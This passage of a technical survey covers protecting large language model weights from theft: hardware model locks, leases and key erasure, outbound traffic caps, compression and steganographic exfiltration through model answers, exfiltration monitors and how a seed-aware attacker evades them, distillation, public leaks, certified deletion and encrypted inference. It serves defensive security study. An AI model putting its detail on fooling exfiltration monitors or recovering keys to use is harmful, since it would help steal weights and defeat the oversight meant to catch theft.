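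LLA does this inside one block of a language model, the first in which unusually large values, called outliers, appear. Li and colleagues cite a study of Llama-7B in which suppressing six outliers did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. The owner selects the neurons that contribute most to the outliers and mixes their values together, so that a thief cannot find a few important ones and ignore the rest. The owner then shuffles the neurons in groups of 16. A small circuit in the accelerator reverses the shuffle with a secret key that sets 56 on-off switches for each group, or 3.5 bits per neuron.

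The tests covered four Minitron language models, each with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. With the right key, their answers are mathematically the same as before. The original models scored between 54.6% and 65.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Li and colleagues report that random wrong keys made all four models unusable at every key length they tried, while wrong keys usually did only slight damage under an older method, HPNN. A 7,168-bit key, which protects 2,048 neurons, added less than 0.1% to the computation.

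They also tried to recover the key. The simulated thief had the locked weights and could query a working copy of the model, adjusting a guess at the shuffle until the two gave similar answers. Each attempt ran for at most two hours. The best attack put up to 86% of the protected neurons back in the right place when there were 256 of them, but never more than 38% when there were 8,192. An alternative lock that flipped the signs of values instead of shuffling them was much weaker, and on one model the attack recovered every bit of its key.

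Two hours on a workstation is a mild test for a model that cost millions of dollars to train. The workstation also had an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card, so the experiments tested how the locked models behave but not how well a real chip would protect the key. To use LLA, a model owner would need an accelerator manufacturer to add the circuit.

### How a thief can get around a locked model

The obvious way to defeat a lock built into a model is to retrain the model. A locked model still contains most of what it learned, and further training can make up for the part that is missing or scrambled. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on three earlier locks by locking a model that recognised handwritten digits and then retraining it on other images without the key. On CIFAR-100, the retrained models reached between 76% and 87% accuracy, compared with 87% for authorised users.

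ADALOC did much better against the attack shown in the table, but that attack looks weak. A very simple classifier trained from scratch on 12,000 images, 20% of the Fashion-MNIST training set, would get about 80% right. The simulated thief got 28.3%, so training a new model would have worked better than using the stolen one. A more careful attacker might freeze the surviving weights and train only the missing ones, whose positions are visible. Wang and colleagues state that they have not analysed thieves who exploit the rule for choosing the key, or tested the method on models that generate text or images.

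LLA scrambles only a small part of the model. In Minitron 8B, the locked block has about 134 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Li and colleagues concede that a thief with enough computing power could replace the whole block by training a new one to imitate a working copy.

A hostile operator might not need to train one. Li and colleagues assume that the thief sees only the model's final outputs, but an operator who can read the accelerator's memory may also see the numbers that enter and leave the locked block. The operator can calculate everything that happens before the shuffle, so the unknown step is a set of linear equations. For Minitron 8B, samples from roughly 16,000 tokens, or a few dozen pages of text, should be enough to solve them. Li and colleagues did not test this attack. Preventing it would mean hiding both the key and the numbers inside the accelerator, which is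 what an enclave is designed to do.

Capturing an unlocked model is simpler still. An authorised user of ADALOC has the full weights in memory while the model runs, and anyone who copies them gets a model with no lock. With LLA, a thief can steal an accelerator that already contains the key. Li and colleagues describe such an accelerator as a licence for all the owner's current and future services, so it would also unlock later models.

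Neither method checks whether the owner still has the machine. The keys don't expire, and the accelerator uses them without contacting anyone. A server stolen with its LLA accelerators would keep running the model without a network connection. To stop it, the owner would have to add a lease, so that the accelerator wipes its key when a renewal doesn't arrive. The model lock would then make the weights useless on other machines, and the lease would limit how long the stolen machine could run them.

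*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys protections for models that generate images and video, and finds a shortage of defences that prevent misuse.

### Open distribution with the owner in control

Developers now either keep a model on their own servers or publish its weights and lose control of it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third arrangement, in which anyone can download a model and run it privately, but each answer needs the owner's permission. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means the model works only within the owner's rules.

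In the ideal version, a user sends the owner a fingerprint, h(x), of a question x. If the owner approves, they send back a token valid only for that question. The model answers well if it receives the question with the correct token, and poorly if the token is missing or wrong. This would be the strictest possible lease, since permission would last for a single answer. A stolen copy would stop working at the next question, but a legitimate copy would also stop working as soon as the network failed.

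The user has the whole model, so if the program simply checks the token and then runs the weights, the user can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want the check to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would destroy what the model has learned.

They prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against a thief with unlimited computing power who can obtain unlimited authorised answers, because the answers eventually reveal how the model behaves. They also prove that a secure scheme would exist if programmers had a practical form of indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so thoroughly that its text reveals nothing useful about how it works. Finally, they prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of answers a thief needs to train a copy grows in proportion to the model's complexity and to 1/ε², where ε is the error the thief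 will accept. A thief who accepts twice the error needs only a quarter as many answers, so an owner who wants to prevent even rough copies must allow far fewer.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects unreported use instead of locking the model. The owner trains the model to give specific secret responses to secret questions, and these pairs serve as fingerprints. Companies that want to offer the model to the public sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission for that question, its operator loses the deposit. If an operator hides a share α of its use, the chance of catching it with n questions is 1 − (1 − α)^n. For an operator that hides 10%, 50 questions give a 99.5% chance.

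In tests, a model with about 7 billion parameters could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and at least half typically survived further training. This may be enough to deter paying customers from breaking their licences. But a thief has signed no licence and paid no deposit, and inspectors can't question a model that the thief runs privately. If the thief sells access to the stolen model, the fingerprints can help the owner prove where it came from.

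## Why erasing a key does not recall a copied model

Destroying a key makes a copy of a model unreadable only if that copy is still encrypted and no thief has the key. A thief who has decrypted the weights or copied the key no longer depends on anything the owner controls, so destroying the owner's key locks out only the owner.

A lease can stop only a program that checks it. The table applies these limits to the five kinds of theft. It lists seizure twice because the result depends on whether the machine is running.

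| Theft | What helps | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the encrypted file | Erasure | No thief has the data key |
| Thief seizes a machine that is switched off | Erasure | The broker has not released the key to the thief |
| Thief seizes a running machine | Expiry, plus erasure to prevent a restart | The thief has not read the memory before the wipe |
| Hostile operator | Expiry once the owner stops renewing, plus erasure to prevent a restart | The operator has not extracted the weights or the key |
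| Thief copies the plaintext weights | Neither | None |
| Thief copies the data key | Neither | The thief has the encrypted file or can still get it |

In the last case, the owner can re-encrypt the weights under a new key and delete every copy of the old file. This works only if no copy has left the owner's control.

### Copying time and lease length

Sending a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. A 24-hour lease therefore leaves enough time to copy a terabyte over the faster connection but not over the slower one.

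A lease shorter than the copying time does not protect the part of the model already copied. Suppose a thief reads the weights from a host's memory and sends them out at 10 megabits a second, a rate at which copying the whole model would take just over nine days. After 24 hours the lease runs out and the host wipes itself. The thief still has 108 gigabytes of unencrypted weights, and nothing the owner does to a key can make them unreadable. The earlier formula for how long a cut-off host can keep serving applies only to that host, not to copies taken from it.

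The thief can also resume copying where it stopped, either on the same host after it reloads or on any other host with the same weights. Ten leases would be enough to copy the whole model.

An owner might regularly change the weights in ways that leave the model's answers exactly the same, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Shlegeris proposed this idea in 2023, and Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They found that a standard matrix calculation undoes much of the change, and they could make one layer useful again with only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

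### Limits on outbound traffic

Another approach is to slow the copying itself. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but it gave no figure. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit gives security staff time to notice and block a theft. Anthropic expected that the limits would eventually make it very difficult to copy the weights before detection, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems.

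*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such limits alongside checks on who is using the service. It also suggests that every message leaving the server should match an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't start a transfer by itself.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by placing the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. These are different from the secure enclaves inside processors. Hardware caps the outbound traffic, so the limit holds even if nobody detects the attack. The draft leaves each organisation to choose its own limit based on the size of its model. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted drives. The limit might make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data.

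The cap on outgoing data only works if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. That may be true for internal research, but a popular public service sends out a great deal of data. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users. If each receives ten pages of text, the total is about three terabytes a day, or 278 megabits a second. A thief who could use the whole allowance would have a terabyte in eight hours.

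Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's hidden reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. Compression can reduce the traffic further. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then compressed them to about 3% of the original size. Applied to the whole service, this would cut the traffic to about 90 gigabytes a day, and a terabyte would take 11 days to send.

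Their most extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers from a large model to a small model outside the boundary. The small model sends questions about its attempt at a problem, then uses the answers to revise the attempt. On eight sets of problems, this fixed between 7% and 72% of the small model's failures on problems that a larger model could solve. But much of the gain came from the small model's extra thinking. On one set of school mathematics problems, it fixed 23% with the large model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a harder competition set, it did better when it answered its own questions.

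### How far a thief can compress the weights

Thieves can use compression too. Ordinary methods have to keep a model fast to run, but a thief can accept a file that needs more training before it works. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to three sizes. They trained each version on a billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.014% of the model's original training data, and tested it on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The last three columns below show the same compression applied to a model with a trillion weights.

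| Bits per weight | MMLU score | Size of a trillion weights | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5% | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 2.03 | 55.5% | 254 GB | 34 minutes | 23.5 days |
| 1.15 | 54.9% | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 13.3 days |
| 0.58 | 48.4% | 73 GB | 10 minutes | 6.7 days |

Compressing the one-terabyte example model from eight bits per weight to 1.15 shrinks it by a factor of about seven. Randomly chosen weights given the same extra training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the training alone did not produce the ability.

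It is uncertain whether a leading model would survive this as well. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, although it received only a twentieth as much extra training. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. But for Llama they measured only the average error in the weights and did not test the model's answers. Larger models also tend to have smaller weights, so the same relative error looks smaller.

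Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if an intruder had to hide the weights in a service's normal answers:

days = compressed size in bits ÷ (bits per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

They assume that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, can use a tenth of each answer and has a 0.1% chance of being caught each day. The chance of finishing undetected is then 0.999^days. For the one-terabyte example, their assumptions give these results:

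| What each account receives per day | 1 TB | 144 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 1,667 days, 19% chance of success | 240 days, 79% |
| The same text and one image | 33 days, 97% | 4.7 days, 99.5% |

The daily chance of detection is little more than a guess. If it were 1%, the thief's chance of success using text and the compressed model would fall from 79% to 9%. Using images makes a larger difference than compressing the model, so a developer might keep image generation on servers that don't have the language model's weights.

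Training a model to resist compression made the weights only 3–10% harder to compress. Brown and colleagues had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. Compressing the model as in the experiment would involve about 800 times as much training, and they did not test deliberate removal. A watermark can help trace a leak, but it doesn't stop the thief from using the model.

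### A key is small enough to pass under any limit

At an outbound limit of one megabit per second, sending a terabyte of weights takes about 93 days, while sending a 32-byte key takes about a quarter of a millisecond. If the encrypted weights are already outside the restricted network, a thief needs only the key, so the limit does not protect the model. Encryption makes this more likely because it encourages owners to keep encrypted weights in cheaper storage or send them to customers.

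Monitoring the answers for hidden data doesn't solve the problem either. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies a compromised server that hides data in its choice of words. A model usually picks each token at random from several plausible ones, using a number called a seed. The owner can repeat a request on a trusted server with the same seed and look for differences. But small rounding errors also cause differences, and 41% to 87% of harmless responses contained at least one.

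Their monitor therefore adds up evidence over many responses. Its score starts at 1, rises after a suspicious response, falls after an ordinary one, and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic and servers stay as they were during calibration. An existing rule that reacted to the first highly suspicious token raised false alarms on nearly every harmless stream.

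In every simulated stream, the monitor caught an attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. That is very fast for catching bulk theft but may be too slow to protect a key. The attack hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits in each token, and the paper's averages imply responses of roughly 200 to 450 tokens. On three of the four models, a 256-bit key would have leaked before the median alarm.

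An attacker who knows the seed can hide data where rounding errors are most likely. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor did not detect the hidden data within 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a key takes about 30 responses, while leaking a 144-gigabyte model takes 38 trillion tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates could slow bulk theft enough but would not stop small secrets from leaking.

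The best defense against a stolen key is to keep the encrypted weights behind the same transfer limit as the unencrypted ones. A thief who gets the key out must still move the weights past that limit, encrypted or not. However, the owner has to give up cheap outside storage, and this defense doesn't work for models on customers' premises.

A second response is to keep the key inside the hardware at all times, as the draft SL5 standard specifies for accelerators. An intruder might still make an accelerator decrypt the weights, but would then have to send out a terabyte of data instead of a 32-byte key. This depends on the hardware resisting the key-extraction attacks described earlier. If the key has to be in ordinary memory during loading, erasing it immediately afterwards at least prevents later intruders from stealing it there.

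The SL5 draft leaves one gap, because large transfers between sites can move on drives, which carry ciphertext outside the limit. Someone who copies a drive in transit then needs only its key to read the weights. The owner could encrypt each shipment under a fresh key and destroy that key as soon as the weights arrive. This is a good use of key erasure because the owner no longer needs the shipped copy.

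### Copying a model through its answers

A thief may be able to imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model to respond similarly to another by using the other's answers, which the developer can collect as a paying customer. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models.

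No key can prevent a customer from training a copy on the model's answers, because the model is running with permission and the customer has to be able to read the answers. Closing the customer's account stops further collection, but the customer keeps the answers already collected. Limits on outbound data hardly help, because they have to let ordinary answers through, and those can be used for training.

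Brown and colleagues note that models trained only on another model's answers typically perform much worse than the original. They also cite 2024 work in which researchers recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface, so answers can sometimes reveal weights as well as behaviour.

Services can make copying harder by revealing less. A model can return not only text but also the probability it gave each possible word, or some of its internal numbers, and these are much more useful than text for imitating it. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes checking each release of such data, just before it leaves protected hardware, against a running total that an attacker cannot reset. The proposal is one inventor's draft, not an adopted standard. Das concedes that anyone allowed to collect ordinary answers can still train a model on them.

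### Leaks and thefts that have become public

The best-known leaks of weights began with people who had permission to use them. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had shared it on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. The weights were readable when they leaked, so destroying a key afterwards would not have disabled the copies. Sending the weights only to attested enclaves might have prevented both leaks.

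Outsiders have stolen weights too. In October 2022 intruders broke into code repositories of NovelAI, an AI writing and image generation company, and the company's image models soon circulated online.

Two widely reported incidents at Anthropic in 2026 did not involve copied weights. In one, on March 31, a release of Claude Code, its programming assistant, accidentally included internal source code. Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake, according to Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026), and sent GitHub a copyright request to take copies down. Such a request can remove copies from a website that cooperates, but not from people's own computers.

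In April Anthropic investigated a report that an unknown group was using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had considered too dangerous to release. The group reportedly got in through an outside supplier's systems (Gizmodo, *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*). One commentator told Fortune (2026) that China must already have access, but inferred this from how easily the group seemed to have got in. Using a model on its owner's servers also differs from having the weights, because the owner can still close the account.

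These cases say little about how often thefts happen, because a careful thief has no reason to publish the copy.

### Why nobody can prove that ordinary data is gone

A customer, or even a thief who has agreed to a settlement, cannot prove to the owner that they have deleted a model stored as ordinary data. The owner could require the holder to answer questions, perform calculations and send a certificate of deletion, but a dishonest holder can first copy the data to a second disk and then follow the procedure with the original. The owner would receive the same messages as if no copy had been made.

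A small device can prove that it has erased its data if it has a known amount of memory and no other storage. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik described filling such a device with random data and asking it for a result that depends on all of that data. If the data takes up the whole memory, nothing old can remain. This method doesn't work against a model thief, who can keep a copy on another disk. A secure enclave can sign a statement that it has wiped its own memory, but the statement doesn't cover copies made elsewhere.

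### What quantum methods can prove

Quantum information is different because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020). Their scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The sender stores random bits in quantum particles, such as photons. For each particle, the sender secretly chooses one of two settings.
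2. Measuring a particle in its own setting reveals the bit. Measuring it in the other setting gives a random result and destroys the bit.
3. The bits stored in the first setting help encrypt the message. Those stored in the second serve as checks.
4. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the second setting and reports the results.
5. The sender compares the results with the check bits.

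The recipient doesn't know which particles are checks. If they measure every particle in the first setting to save the message, they have to guess the check bits. With 100 checks, their chance of guessing them all is 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. If they measure only a tenth of the particles this way, each check has a 95% chance of passing, and the chance of passing 1,000 checks is about 5 × 10^−23. A real system would have to tolerate some errors from noise, so it would need more checks.

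Broadbent and Islam proved that a recipient who has provided a valid deletion certificate cannot read the message, even if they later get the key and have unlimited computing power. A storage company could use this to prove that it had given up an encrypted backup. The particles would need to carry only the encrypted 256-bit data key, and the weights could stay in an ordinary file. Bartusek and Khurana extended the idea to public-key encryption and other methods in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2023).

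The recipient must not have the decryption key before deleting the ciphertext. But a host that runs a model needs the key and has already used it to decrypt the weights into ordinary numbers, which it can copy.

Secure key leasing is for recipients who need to decrypt. In *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2023), Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues make the decryption key a quantum state. The user can decrypt with it repeatedly and later return it. If the returned key passes a test, the user can no longer decrypt anything encrypted after that. Agrawal and colleagues proved this is possible with any standard secure public-key encryption. Secure key leasing would solve the problem of secretly copied keys, at least for users who return theirs.

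Leasing a quantum decryption key would not recall a copied model, because the user can decrypt the weights once, save them and then return a valid key. A thief can also refuse to return the key, and the owner would then know only that it has not been returned. The host would need a quantum computer to use the key and a quantum memory to preserve it for the whole lease, and today's data-centre servers have neither.

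To prevent saved copies, the model itself would have to be a quantum state. Ananth and La Placa studied leasing whole programs in this form in *Secure Software Leasing* (2021) and proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no method can work for every program, even among programs that users cannot reconstruct from the programs' outputs. Where a method exists, the user needs a quantum computer to run the program, and no quantum computer comes close to running a large language model.

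## Running a model while its weights stay encrypted

With homomorphic encryption, a host can calculate on encrypted weights without decrypting them, so it has no readable copy for anyone to steal. The result is also encrypted, so someone with the key has to decrypt it. Cryptographers have known since 2009 how to run any calculation on encrypted data, but for large language models this is still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Most published systems for these models encrypt the user's prompt and leave the weights readable.

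### A weighted sum with encrypted weights

Suppose an artificial neuron has the weights 5 and 2 and receives the inputs 4 and 3. Its output is 5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 26. The owner wants the host to do this calculation without learning the weights.

1. The owner chooses a secret key, the number 1,009.
2. To encrypt a weight, the owner adds a random multiple of 1,009. The 5 becomes 5 + 37 × 1,009 = 37,338, and the 2 becomes 2 + 52 × 1,009 = 52,470.
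3. The host calculates 37,338 × 4 + 52,470 × 3 = 306,762.
4. The owner divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 26.

The added multiples of 1,009 are still multiples of 1,009 after the host's calculation, so they don't affect the remainder when the result is divided by 1,009. The host can also multiply two encrypted numbers. For example, 37,338 and 52,470 are encrypted forms of 5 and 2, and their product leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 1,009.

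This toy version is easy to break. A thief who guesses that the first weight is 5 can subtract it and factor the remaining 37,333 into 37 × 1,009. Real schemes also add a small random error to each encrypted number, so that no exact multiple is left to factor. The errors grow as the host calculates, especially when it multiplies, and the result is unreadable if they get too large.

### What a transformer needs

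Most recent systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS. One CKKS ciphertext can typically hold a list of 32,768 numbers. The host can add two lists, multiply them position by position, or rotate a list so that every entry shifts by the same number of places. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and programmers have to rebuild every step of a transformer from these operations.

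Most of the work is multiplying large matrices. This combines numbers from different positions, so the host has to rotate the lists many times. Each rotation requires a slow step called key switching, which often takes most of the running time, according to *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025). Arranging the numbers better can save a lot of time. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an arrangement that cut the time for multiplying by one layer's weights from 41 seconds to 5 for an open Meta model with 8 billion weights.

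CKKS cannot directly calculate exponentials, divisions or square roots, so the host approximates them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 is close to eˣ near zero. At x = −0.5 it gives 0.625, close to the correct value of 0.607, but at x = −5 it gives 8.5 instead of 0.007. Each polynomial therefore works only over a limited range, and a few unusually large values inside the model force designers to use longer polynomials that cover a wider range. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on sample texts and added a safety margin, but an unusual prompt could still fall outside them. They also found that the model tolerated fairly large errors in some functions, which let them cut the highest power of x for one function from an average of 64 to 23.

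A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. The host then has to refresh it by bootstrapping, which in effect carries out the decryption steps under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports tests on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. The setup allowed 13 multiplications between refreshes, and each refresh took 0.37 seconds on an H100. Generating one token took 544 seconds, including about 395 seconds for 1,072 refreshes.

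### Encrypting the prompt or the weights

*Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) described the arrangement most systems still use. The user encrypts data and sends it to a company, which runs its model on the ciphertext and returns a prediction only the user can read. This could protect a patient's records from a cloud company, but it doesn't stop a thief from taking the weights, which the company's server holds in readable form. Fan and colleagues state that their system does not protect the weights.

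| Encrypted data | Who has the key | What the host can read | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | User | Weights | User |
| Weights only | Model owner | Prompt | Model owner, who passes it on |
| Both | User and owner each have one | Neither | User, after the owner has helped to decrypt it |

Zama, a developer of homomorphic encryption, leaves the weights readable for three reasons given in its *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*. Using two keys complicates the scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by an ordinary number, and users who can ask unlimited questions may still learn about the model from its answers. Zama instead suggests running the model on a server the owner trusts, which doesn't help an owner whose model runs on someone else's machine.

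Fan and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how much encrypting the weights would slow a model down. For a 128-token prompt, each layer of Llama 3 8B does about 200 times as many multiplications by unencrypted weights as multiplications of two encrypted values. The multiplications by weights took 5.3 seconds and the others 0.8, so each multiplication of two encrypted values took about 30 times as long. If every multiplication by a weight were that slow, the prompt would take about an hour and a half instead of six minutes. A method designed for encrypted weights might be faster.

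Encrypted weights would also be harder to store. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B's weights take up 112 terabytes in the format CKKS needs, even before encryption. They compressed this to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns. Encryption hides those patterns and doubles the size, so the encrypted weights would need more than 200 terabytes.

Tests with encrypted weights have used much smaller models. In *Volley Revolver* (2022), a server ran a small image-recognition network on 32 images at once, with both images and weights encrypted. *HE-MAN* (2023) is a set of tools that lets an owner run a model on an untrusted server with its weights encrypted, but encrypting the weights makes the model run more slowly. *FAME* (2025) describes an accelerator that multiplies two encrypted matrices, and notes that earlier accelerators were typically designed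 for unencrypted models.

### When every answer needs the owner

In one design that Cheng and colleagues considered for OML, the owner publishes the model with its weights encrypted and decrypts an answer only if the user has permission for that question. They say encryption often makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, and they consider the design infeasible for full-scale language models today. The design also hides only the weights, leaving the architecture visible.

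If the owner suspects theft, they can stop decrypting without having to erase anything. The thief has no order to block and no unexpired lease to use up. A thief who reads the host's memory, even with the hardware attacks described earlier, gets only ciphertext. The decryption key never leaves the owner, so a thief cannot obtain it with forged attestation evidence. Destroying that key would also make running hosts useless, whereas after ordinary key erasure they can keep running the model until they restart.

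However, the service stops as soon as the host loses contact with the owner. The illustrative site from earlier would lose access to its model in all six of its yearly outages, for a total of 12 hours. Under a lease with a 4-hour margin, it would have 0.375 lockouts a year, assuming outage lengths follow a Pareto distribution. If the owner's decryption service failed, all customers would lose access to their models immediately, but they would recover quickly because the encrypted weights stay loaded. The host could keep calculating during the outage and store the encrypted answers until the owner can decrypt them.

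A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the key holder decrypts every token, they have to stay in contact until the answer is finished. Kanpak and Unat found that generating 16 tokens with GPT-2 small this way would take 4.72 hours. They built a system that chooses each token under encryption, so the key holder only has to decrypt the finished answer. In their tests the user held the key and the weights were readable, but an owner who held the key would also have to choose between the two methods. Decrypting only finished answers makes short outages less disruptive, while decrypting each token lets the owner cut off a thief mid-answer.

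The owner also has to be careful about what they decrypt. In the worked example, a dishonest host could send back 37,338, the encrypted weight, and claim it was an answer. The owner would then decrypt it and return 5, the actual weight. Most of these systems assume that everyone follows the procedure, which a thief would not do. The owner could demand proof that a ciphertext came from a proper run of the model, but this would take still more computation.

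The owner can also slow a thief by returning only the chosen token. Llama 3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so each one returned reveals at most 17 bits. Extracting 8 billion weights at four bits each would take almost two billion tokens. If the owner returned whole ciphertexts of 32,768 numbers, the thief would need only about 244,000 of them.

Kanpak and Unat mention a known attack that recovers a CKKS key from decrypted results. It doesn't affect their system, because the user never sends decrypted results back to the server. An owner who returns decrypted results to an untrusted host would have to guard against the attack, for example by adding random noise to them first.

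### Splitting the weights between parties

Secure multiparty computation hides the weights by splitting them among several parties. To share the weight 5 between two servers, the owner could give 812 to server A and 202 to server B. These add up to 1,014, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 1,009. Neither number alone reveals anything about the weight. If the input is 4, A calculates 812 × 4 = 3,248 and B calculates 202 × 4 = 808. The total is 4,056, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 1,009, and 20 is the product of 5 and 4.

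The servers can do this step without communicating, but its results are also split. Multiplying split weights by split values requires the servers to exchange messages, as does computing the nonlinear functions, and both happen in every layer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about 285 gigabytes of traffic for a system called Iron and 60 for its successor, BOLT, both running BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights. At one gigabit per second, sending that data takes 38 minutes for Iron and 8 for BOLT.

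If the servers pool their shares, they can rebuild the weights, so one operator must not control them all. The owner could keep one share and give the other to the customer's host. A thief who took the host would then have only random numbers. The owner would have the same control over every answer, and the same exposure to outages, as with homomorphic encryption, but would have to do part of the calculation for every answer. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, all the cryptographic methods it covers require the provider to run the protocol. An owner with enough servers for that could run the whole model on them instead of sending the weights out.

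Some designs prepare one-time keys in advance to save time later. The tests in *FuseFSS* (2026) use two servers and count the work of making such keys for each run of the model. An owner who made these keys could give the servers a day's supply, which would let them keep running through an outage. If the owner sent no more, the servers would stop when the keys ran out. This would act as a lease that expires after a set number of answers instead of a set number of hours. The two servers could still rebuild the weights if they colluded.

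### Speed, traffic and accuracy

The table compares recent measurements. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) built software that automatically divides encrypted calculations between GPUs. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) found a way to reuse encrypted results from earlier tokens. *From Models to Services* reports the time for PUMA, a multiparty system, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports the time for BumbleBee, another multiparty system.

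| Source or system | Task | Hardware | Time | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 seconds | Readable |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | The same | One H100; eight H100s | 370 seconds; 62 seconds | Readable |
| You and colleagues | The same, plus two public tokens | One H100; eight H100s | 94.5 seconds; 25.3 seconds | Readable |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one new token | One A100 | Under 100 seconds (estimate) | Readable |
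| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, one new token | One H100 | 544 seconds | Readable |
| PUMA | LLaMA-7B, one new token | Three parties | About 5 minutes | Split between the parties |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B, one new token | Two parties, no GPUs | About 8 minutes | Readable to the provider, hidden from the user |

Jayashankar and colleagues report that ordinary inference on one H100 takes 0.03 seconds for a 128-token prompt. The fastest encrypted run on one H100 took about 3,000 times as long. The gap is probably wider for generating text, because an A100 can read all 16 gigabytes of Llama 3 8B's weights from its memory in about 8 milliseconds, roughly the time one ordinary token takes. At 100 seconds per token, encrypted inference would be about 12,000 times slower, and a 400-token answer would take 11 hours.

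The estimates for new tokens are uncertain. Yu and colleagues added up the times for separate parts of the calculation, and their system does not choose the next token under encryption. Kanpak and Unat's formula predicts that refreshing ciphertexts alone would take 26 minutes per token for the same model.

Progress has been fast. NEXUS, an earlier method, would take an estimated 13,271 seconds for a 128-token prompt on four A100s. With the same number of A100s, Jayashankar and colleagues took 155 seconds, and You and colleagues took 59. Another improvement of that size would make encrypted prompts practical for many uses, but the use of encrypted weights would still be held back by the slower multiplications and the extra storage.

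Homomorphic encryption needs much less communication than the multiparty systems. With Jayashankar and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext is at most about 24 megabytes. The server also needs 10 to 50 gigabytes of auxiliary keys, but it can store and reuse them.

Encryption seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. BERT scored 69.3% both with and without encryption in Jayashankar and colleagues' test of whether one sentence follows from another. *MOAI* (2026), another method for encrypted transformers, had a negligible effect on Llama 3 8B's scores in a set of language tests. Errors matter more when a model generates text, because one wrong token can change everything after it. Kanpak and Unat's encrypted model chose a different token from the unencrypted model at some steps.

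### Keeping a small secret part in an enclave

Some designs get much closer to normal speed by hiding only a small part of the model. An enclave on the main processor is too slow to run a large model by itself, and many GPUs have no enclave mode. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which the enclave disguises the weights, sends them to an ordinary GPU for the large multiplications, and converts the results back.

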